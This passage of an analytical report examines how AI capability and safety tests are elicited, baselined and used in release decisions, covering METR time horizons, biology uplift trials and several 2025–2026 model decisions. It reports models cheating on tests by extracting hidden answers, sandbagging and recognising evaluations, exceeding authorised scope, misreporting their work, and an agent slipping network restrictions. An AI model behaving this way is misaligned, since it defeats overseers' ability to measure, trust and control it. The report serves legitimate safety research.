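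3. Test the model with at least as much elicitation as the attacker could manage. For a highly skilled attacker, this means using the best known prompts, tools and scaffolds, as well as fine-tuning, until further effort brings little improvement.
4. Set the danger threshold low enough that a moderate improvement after release would not make the model dangerous.
5. Watch for new attacks and better elicitation techniques, and revise the argument when they appear.

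The low threshold in step 4 provides the safety margin. Suppose apprentices score 40% on the tasks and the model scores 10% after a thorough effort. A gain of 12 points, about the average from larger budgets on FrontierMath, would take the model to 22%, still well below the apprentices. A jump as large as the one from 5% to 71% with Naptime's framework would take it past them. A jump that large is less likely when the testers have already used good tools, but a developer can't assume that without measuring how much each additional effort adds.

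The curves from McFadyen and colleagues provide such a measurement, and they would make this argument difficult for recent models. On 71 cyber tasks, the scores of all ten models were still rising at a budget of 50 million tokens, though some may have been rising slowly, since the researchers counted any gain above one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. A developer might still argue that a poorly funded attacker couldn't afford such budgets, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 already solve nearly all of the longest tasks with much smaller ones. Their developers can no longer say that the models lack the skill, so they would have to show that safeguards prevent misuse.

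Goemans and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their approach. Evaluators can learn many of the best techniques from public rankings, but some people have reasons to keep their methods secret. A government with a private collection of software faults could use it to fine-tune a model better than the evaluators can. Commercial pressure might lead a developer to choose tasks on which its model does badly. A developer that has released a model openly can't withdraw it when someone discovers a better technique. A wider safety margin helps with the first two problems, but not with a biased choice of tasks.

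Some companies have adopted the principle of matching the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that says elicitation should reflect the resources available to the attackers it considers. The reviewers gave the framework 75% on this criterion and asked for more detail about those resources. Without that detail, outsiders cannot check whether the testers did enough.

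The approach works best when the danger comes from people misusing a model, because evaluators have no attacker to match when a model acts harmfully on its own.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as hypothetical and thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Fine-tuning is a partial defence, because a model would have trouble hiding a skill while testers train it to succeed. It is less useful for testing whether a model would choose to cause harm, since it may change the behaviour testers want to observe.

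The main worry with this kind of test is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises it is being tested. A clean result is less informative if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Alexa Pan's July 2026 analysis of the problem examines detection rates, and a simple calculation shows why they matter.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model would behave dangerously. It runs a test that raises a false alarm for 5% of safe models. Among 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe, and about 902 of the safe ones would pass.

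| Share of dangerous models the test detects | Dangerous models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 30% | 35 | 3.7% |

A clean result reduces the developer's estimate of the risk from 5% to 0.6% if the test detects 90% of dangerous models, but only to 3.7% if it detects 30%. The company in the earlier example should delay a release when the risk is above 2%, so a clean result would justify release only in the first case. Evaluation awareness could account for the whole difference in detection. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models that don't recognise it will catch only 30% overall if two thirds of dangerous models recognise it and behave well.

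The developer would see the same clean result in both cases. To know which estimate to use, it needs separate evidence of how often the test detects dangerous models. Researchers could train some models to misbehave, as they trained others to hide abilities, and count how many the test detects. That would give a detection rate for those models, but a model that became dangerous during ordinary training might be better at recognising the test.

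## Human baselines and what a score means without one

Leading AI models correctly answer 55% to 61% of the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory experiments have gone wrong. SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, gave parts of it to about three dozen leading experts, who averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A reader who saw only the models' score would not know how hard the questions are, and might think the score mediocre, as it would be in most exams.

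A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Only 32.4% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with one. Even with a baseline, what a score means depends on who took the test. One newspaper reports that the latest models do about as well as teams of top virologists. They are far ahead of a typical expert working alone.

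Human baselines also depend on people's time, tools and pay. Suppose a model scores 40% on a programming test. Paid crowdworkers who spend ten minutes on each question might score 15%, and specialists with the same ten minutes 35%. Specialists with a day, a search engine and a bonus for correct answers might score 70%. The model's developer and a critic could then truthfully make opposite claims about whether it beats experts, because each could cite a different specialist score.

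Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that the usual methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support claims of "superhuman" performance. Their checklist covers every stage from baseline design and recruitment to analysis and reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, likewise calls for reporting how many people took part, how they qualified and how their test differed from the model's.

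The right comparison also depends on the claim. An employer who wants to replace a contractor should compare the model with contractors. An evaluator judging danger needs to know what people could do without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring harmful capability uplift, which it defines as how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. On that definition, a model that outscores every virologist adds no danger if its users can't use its answers to cause harm, and a model that scores below the experts could still be dangerous if it helps a beginner do so.

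### How METR turns human time into a score

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the metric, partly because ordinary benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays people to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

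If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean of their times is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. The ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. If a fourth person gives up after eight hours, METR ignores that attempt. Counting it as eight hours would raise the geometric mean to 2.8 hours, and the person might have needed longer than that to finish.

Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. On the kind of curve METR fits, the model's 50% horizon is two hours. If METR had hired people who worked twice as fast, the same results would give a horizon of one hour.

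METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task with little background, whereas an employee usually knows the project already. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelance contractor, and thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take.

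METR also warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours or do any two-hour job. GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. In a list of limitations that METR published, one of the original study's main authors says that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research. The same author puts little weight on exact values. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at four hours and 49 minutes, but the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

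Human baselines are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for six of the original 14 but only five of the 31, and estimated the rest. The larger set narrowed the margins of error, but it also changed the results. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The time horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration may reflect the choice of tasks.

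### Too slow or too fast

The most detailed published criticism of METR's baseline is *Against the METR graph*, by the writer Nathan Witkin. He points out that the original study used 286 successful human attempts at 97 of its main tasks, or about three per task. METR recruited most of the participants through its employees' professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus, so Witkin argues that most people would have earned more by working slowly.

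He also cites METR's comparison with the engineers who maintain its software. On problems from that software, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired. If that ratio applied to every task, a five-hour horizon would shrink to between 17 minutes and an hour. It probably doesn't, because maintainers have an unusually large advantage on code they know well. The slower baseline also has some justification, since a model is seeing the code for the first time too. But a company deciding whether a model can replace its experienced staff should use the maintainers' times as the baseline.

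Others think the baseline is biased in the opposite direction. A writer for Epoch AI says the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move to a task they expected to pay more. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one task's designer objects that people could drop tasks when they were making no progress, and that METR mostly cut them off at eight hours. Because only successful attempts count, both rules would tend to make hard tasks look shorter than they are.

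METR argued in its original study that a constant error leaves the growth rate unchanged. Witkin answers that the error may not be constant, because expertise might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. A rise in the horizon from five minutes to five hours is a 60-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings, which would take about 41 months at one doubling every seven months. If experts also needed five minutes for the short task but only one hour for the long one, the real increase would be 12-fold, or 3.6 doublings over the same 41 months, and the doubling time would be 11.5 months.

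The recordings METR reviewed suggest an error in the opposite direction. On tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This inflates the measured times for short tasks more than for long ones, so correcting it would make growth look faster. Nobody knows which effect is larger. METR's published intervals don't account for either, because they treat the human times as exact. They only show how results vary with the choice of tasks and runs.

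The critique seriously weakens statements such as "this model can do five hours of human work". It does less to weaken the claim that models have improved rapidly, since even the 11.5-month doubling time implies a 12-fold rise in under four years. Witkin goes too far when he says that no meaningful conclusions can be drawn from the data. He predicts that engineers chosen and paid differently would produce a flatter trend, which METR or anyone else could test by hiring such engineers.

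METR's fixed 50% success rate is another difficulty, because people also fail long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online analysis, argues for comparing the model's success rate with the human one at each task length. A model's horizon is then the length at which its success rate drops to the human level. On METR's data, this gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. A follow-up post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, explains that the model had roughly caught up with METR's baseline, whose participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. If properly motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon drops to 35.9 minutes. Comparing models with people at each length is sensible, but METR's human data aren't good enough for it.

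### One model with three horizons

A model's horizon can also depend on how METR scores cheating, as it did when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

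| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

When a model cheats on a task, evaluators don't learn whether it could have solved the task honestly. Scoring the attempt as either a failure or a success assumes an answer. Leaving it out avoids that assumption but removes the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The highest resulting estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, that is more than two and a half years of progress.

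METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out two of them. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion is reasonable, but METR based it on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and relied little on the horizon itself. More human baselines would not have helped much, because METR didn't know which of the model's successes to count.

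### From exam questions to the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test has a clearer comparison with people. According to a February post for METR (2026) by a senior author of the laboratory trial described below, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The worry is that such a model could coach a beginner through making a virus.

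The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model with an expert baseline of 21.1% on the test's questions without images. It describes the test as measuring virology knowledge rather than the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The test doesn't directly measure whether such knowledge helps a beginner, which would require a study of beginners in a laboratory.

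In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. Participants had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each person was in.

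The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that researchers use to carry genes. Together with two supporting tasks, these resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI models completed all three, compared with five without them. The table compares these results with what people had expected.

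| Completed the core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Other results were more favourable to the models. Among all participants, 68.8% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

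Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model like those the AI Security Institute uses. They estimated that AI assistance multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is wide enough that AI assistance could make no difference or lower the chance of success, though the analysis gave an 85.5% chance that it helps. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance.

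### What nine completions can show

With only nine completions in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI models doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 36% of the time. If the models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.4%, the trial would still miss the effect about a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would require roughly 630 participants, about four times as many as took part.

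The missing evidence matters because even a modest effect could be important. Among 1,000 similar people making a serious attempt, the rise from 6.6% to 12.3% would mean 57 more successes. A policymaker who reads "no significant difference" as "no difference" could overlook a possible effect of that size.

The trial is much better evidence against a large effect. If models had raised the completion rate by 15 percentage points, as the forecasters expected, it would have been very unlikely to see only four completions among 77 people. The senior author reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the result. The trial also showed that few beginners could finish these tasks with the internet alone, which had been a major point of disagreement.

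The result applies to models from mid-2025. Participants began with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 didn't arrive until August, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before the trial ended. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests, so those classifiers can't explain the result. But because the researchers supplied the laboratory, bought the materials and split the work into separate tasks, completing all three core tasks was easier than setting up a laboratory and running such a project from start to finish.

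### Why the exam and the trial disagreed

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, the questions on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test may not represent what a beginner needs. Experts wrote them in technical language, and beginners, unlike experts, often can't tell when a model's answer is wrong or ask a better follow-up question. Second, laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, which would help explain why both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

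The other explanation is that participants didn't know how to use the models well. About 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Participants may have needed more than the four hours of training they got, or even the models' best answers may not have been good enough.

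Later evidence supports the last possibility. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and the research organisation RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The original trial had already found that models struggled with assembling DNA. They frequently proposed incorrect sequences and materials, so the people who used them were no more likely to order the right supplies, though they ordered sooner.

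If hand skills were the main obstacle, a more knowledgeable chatbot would make little difference, but if the main obstacle was bad advice, the improvement in models since 2025 could produce a much larger effect. SecureBio has an interest in the answer, because it developed the virology test whose relevance the trial put in doubt. But the trial's control group gives its argument some support. More than half of those participants, who worked without models, learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on practical technique. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* and warn against relying on laboratory inexperience for security, because they think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills.

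Neither article shows that better advice leads to more completed experiments. Testing this requires another laboratory trial, and none with 2026 models appears to have been published.

### Larger gains at a computer

Uplift studies can also use written problems, which cost less than laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study used eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, beginners with models outperformed experts who had only the internet.

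The published multiplier of 4.16 looks less dramatic beside the underlying scores. A commentary called *Novice Uplift?* puts beginners' average accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them. Those rounded averages give a ratio of about 3.4, so the published figure presumably comes from a different calculation. Even with a model, beginners got most of the problems wrong. The 12-point gain may still matter more for safety than a rise from 60% to 72% would, if almost no beginner could solve the problems without a model.

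*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares this study with the laboratory trial, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different people, tasks and measures of success, so the difference between 4.16 and 1.42 doesn't isolate the effect of the laboratory.

Comparing models alone with beginners using models separates a model's ability to answer questions from a user's ability to get those answers from it. The models alone often scored higher. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with models scored 28%, about half the score of the latest models alone. Some of that gap may exist because the models tested alone were newer, but lab skills can't explain any of it because the test involved no lab work. A benchmark that tests only the model can therefore overstate how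 much the model helps a beginner, even on the benchmark's own questions.

### What a cheap test can still do

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends question-based tests because they are much cheaper to repeat than laboratory trials and can help rule out dangerous capabilities. If a model does much worse than experts on troubleshooting questions, even after thorough elicitation, it is unlikely to be a good laboratory coach. Developers could once use low scores in this way, but models now beat experts on most such tests, so the scores no longer help rule out that capability. The laboratory trial shows that high scores don't establish that a model is a good coach either.

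The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of creating two sets of biology questions, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Time is a harder constraint than money. The trial occupied four people for more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. A company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

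The senior author therefore proposes running trials perhaps twice a year and using the results to interpret the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. Nobody can yet say how much practical difference a ten-point rise on a virology test makes, because there has been only one large trial. If several trials found that such a rise usually came with a certain increase in completed laboratory work, a developer could estimate the practical effect of a new score.

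## Which policy conclusions rested on weak measurement

A faulty test weakens a policy only if the policy relied on that test. AI companies have used test results to declare models safe, to justify extra safeguards and, in at least one case, to cancel a release. These decisions need different amounts of evidence, so a test that is too weak to support one can still be enough to support another.

### Which tests decision-makers use

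People seem to make few important decisions on published benchmarks alone. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them for *More than Marketing?*. Eight worked in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. All three groups found benchmarks useful for comparing models. Researchers often treated a better score as success in itself, but people in product and policy usually wanted more evidence before they acted.

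Bad results carried more weight than good ones. One research engineer said that a very poor score could be a "hammer blow" that ended a project, while a good score did not guarantee a release. A software developer had never seen anyone make a launch decision because of a benchmark. One policy researcher said that policy depends on what a model can do in absolute terms, whereas a benchmark mostly shows that one model is better than another. An engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not much use for judging which of two people is healthier.

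Cautious evaluators of dangerous capabilities would treat a high score as a reason to act and a low score as only a starting point. Companies have often treated low scores as sufficient.

People who build safety benchmarks also doubt that anyone uses them for decisions. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five such developers, four of them in industry. The industry developers said that the safety evaluations informing important decisions at their companies were internal ones, based on simulated attacks, user logs and user feedback. One developer had posted his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether anyone had adopted it. Another thought that companies often publicised safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign". Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He gave each dataset an expiry date because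 he expected models to be trained on anything he published.

These are small samples. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media, and three policy interviewees can't represent governments. But the two studies' findings agree, and they suggest that flaws in public safety benchmarks affected fewer release decisions than the number of flawed benchmarks would imply. The flaws can still mislead customers and journalists, who see the published scores. Release decisions depend more on internal tests, which outsiders know mainly through the reports companies publish with new models.

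### What a low score has to prove

A company that says "the model scored low, so it is safe" is relying on several assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart name three of them:

- The testers have thought of every way in which the model could cause serious harm.
- Success on the test tasks is necessary for success at the dangerous task.
- The testers brought out enough of the model's ability.

The second assumption is that an attacker needs the skill that the company tested. Suppose a company asks a model to write an attack program from scratch, and the model fails. An attacker might instead ask it to adapt a program that someone else has published, so the model could be dangerous without passing the test.

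The company also has to know which score would indicate danger, which usually takes a human baseline or an uplift study. If the company is 80% sure of each of the four assumptions, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 41% (0.8⁴). If any of them is false, the low score no longer shows that the model is safe, though it may still be. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that when developers can't justify their assumptions, nobody should infer anything about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests.

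The conclusion "We cannot rule out danger, so we will add safeguards" is much easier to support. The company needs a plausible route to harm and no convincing argument that the model is incapable of causing it. Poor tests can even strengthen the case, since they are one reason the company can't rule out the danger.

### Claims of safety in 2025

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued that the evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to support their conclusions. His main complaint was that the companies often reported strong results and then said the model was not too dangerous, without explaining what result would have changed their minds.

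| Model and subject | Reported result | Company's conclusion | Missing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, biology | Matched or beat experts on three of four tests and did well on the fourth | "On the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices | How scores translate into help for a novice |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, biology | Scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human comparison | Does not consistently get users through the key stages | Whether a model better than experts would still count as safe |
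| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, biology | Less capable than Claude Opus 4 | Below the threshold for stronger safeguards | Which tests decided the matter |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, cyber attack | 70% on professional-level hacking challenges | No dangerous capability | What score would be dangerous |

He also gave examples of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic had noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, which may answer the criticism, but Anthropic did not explain why they weren't comparable.

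Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability first gave a score of about 0.15, based on a single attempt at each task. When the company recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it rose to about 0.72. The model was the same in both cases, but a reader of the first figure could easily have thought it far from dangerous.

Stein-Perlman called his elicitation examples cherry-picked, so they don't show how well companies usually test. The three companies had also disclosed more than some competitors. Meta, for example, said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but did not publish the results. Stein-Perlman also accepted that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety, although the company hadn't stated its threshold.

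The published evidence for OpenAI's judgement that o3 fell short of its threshold was poor, but better measurement in early 2025 might have supported the same judgement. The later laboratory trial, whose participants began with o3 and other models of that period, found no large improvement in what beginners could do. Better measurement was more likely to have changed the cyber conclusions. A company whose model scored 70% on professional-level challenges, and which had not stated what score would be dangerous, could have reached either conclusion, so a proper comparison with human attackers might well have changed its decision.

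Stein-Perlman did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or releases. If he was right, better tests would have changed little. Several later decisions count against his prediction.

### Precaution in biology

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its strongest model, in May 2025, it added tighter security and filters against help with weapons as a precaution. It said it had not established that the model had crossed its danger threshold, but could no longer rule this out. In July OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. It said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was adding the safeguards as a precaution. By August, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

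Better measurement would probably not have changed these decisions. To reverse them, a company would have needed good evidence that its model gave beginners little help. Even the laboratory trial did not rule out a modest effect. Doing so would have required a study several times larger, which no company could have run in the weeks before a release.

Anthropic's decision about Claude Sonnet 4, which it released on the same day as Opus 4, was more vulnerable to measurement error. The company did not apply the stronger safeguards to Sonnet 4 because it judged the model to be below the threshold. Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but it could still have been above the threshold if Opus 4 was well above it. An uplift study of Sonnet 4 could have confirmed or overturned the decision.

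Once a company assumes its model is dangerous, its claim to safety depends on its safeguards, so those need testing too. In August 2025 Stein-Perlman reviewed the four companies' evidence. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence that their filters were hard to get around. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about how well its filters worked. xAI reported that its model answered none of the harmful requests in its tests by default, and 1% when testers used a jailbreak, yet the model did not refuse direct questions about making sarin, a nerve agent. He allowed that xAI might have made its safeguards narrow on purpose. Either way, the 0% result applied only to the requests xAI had chosen to test.

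Filters are also useless against someone who steals the model and runs it without them. Stein-Perlman thought a criminal group could carry out such a theft, and he found most of the companies' security claims either unexplained or too weak to rule it out. Because the companies had acted as a precaution, they depended less on capability tests, but they still had to show that their protections worked.

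### Two tests of whether a model stays within its limits

The same division between warnings and reassurances appeared in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September OpenAI designated it as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human involvement, or if it can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's rules then require safeguards even during development.

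Before the launch, OpenAI said it would at first limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers, then widen access for defenders. It based this decision on what the model could do, so a more precise test probably would not have reversed it.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also called the model the company's most aligned and said that users could delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. One piece of evidence was a test that OpenAI built after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on.

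The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in simulations where it could attack software it had no permission to touch. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the results. The models ranked in opposite orders on the two tests.

| Model | Went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | Completed an unsanctioned simulated attack (AISI) |
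|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 0% (smaller set of tests) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Differences in the models' skill may explain part of the disagreement. AISI counted completed attacks, so its figure rises when a model becomes better at attacking as well as when it becomes more willing to attack. If two models each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, but one succeeded in 20% of its attempts and the other in 95%, they would complete attacks in 6% and 28.5% of runs. Those rates are close to the real figures, even though the two models in the example are equally willing to attack.

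Skill can't explain everything AISI saw. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then took it anyway. In some runs it kept attacking after the instructions prohibited anything not listed. AISI cautioned that it had tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

A customer who saw only OpenAI's 0% could reasonably have concluded that GPT-6 Astra stays within its limits, but the AISI result shows that this was too broad. More varied tests would have weakened OpenAI's claim about delegation, but they might not have stopped the release, because the company also relied on restricted access and on monitoring that could interrupt unauthorised activity.

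### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

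Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another way, by being less prone to "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing a task. Jain described a difficult balance between keeping a model within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. Refusal tests have the same problem. A company that measured only task completion would have seen GPT-6.1 Astra as progress, while testing for obedience alone might favor a model that gives up early.

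OpenAI could justify stopping without a precise estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, because its testers had watched the model misreport its actions and exceed its permission. But Jain's phrase suggests that the model failed narrowly, and small measurement errors matter most near a threshold. Suppose OpenAI allowed a model to exceed its permission in at most 2% of runs, and the model did so in 15 of 500. The observed rate would be 3%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.8% to 4.9%, so the true rate could be acceptable and a larger test could have reversed the decision. This is less likely for the real model, because it had failed on both scope and honest reporting.

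Besides the tests, OpenAI was under pressure from an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models. That agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but the incident may have made OpenAI less willing to release a doubtful model. It also shows that some of the strongest responses have followed real events, which, unlike test results, did not have to be validated as a proxy for something else.

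The cancellation applied to one model. By late October OpenAI had released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra. According to Help Net Security, the company claimed that Terra was more likely than its own predecessor to stay within scope and be honest about obstacles.

### What the next model's tests left open

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report as saying that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, and honest reporting was one of the areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. Both newer models were compared with GPT-6 Astra, so these statements don't show how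 much GPT-6.2 improved on the shelved model.

The safety report also says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, so similar scores are weaker evidence that it will behave as well as GPT-6 Astra in real use.

For OpenAI's decision, this matters most in biology. The company placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its High level for biological and chemical capabilities, below Critical. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list the tests for each level separately from those that are only "informational". This partly answers Stein-Perlman's complaint that readers couldn't tell which tests had decided the matter.

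The test results conflict. thezvi reports that the model scored slightly below GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's High-level tests and slightly above it on the Critical-level tests. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back. The results could also conflict because the tests measure different skills under the same label, which is common among safety benchmarks.

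OpenAI already treats the model as dangerous, so its present safeguards don't depend on a low score. Classifying the model below Critical does depend on low scores, and the evaluators disagree about how much it improved. Better measurement could change that classification. thezvi doubts, without much confidence, that the model belongs at the Critical level, and OpenAI says it has begun preparing for a model that does.

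### What European law requires

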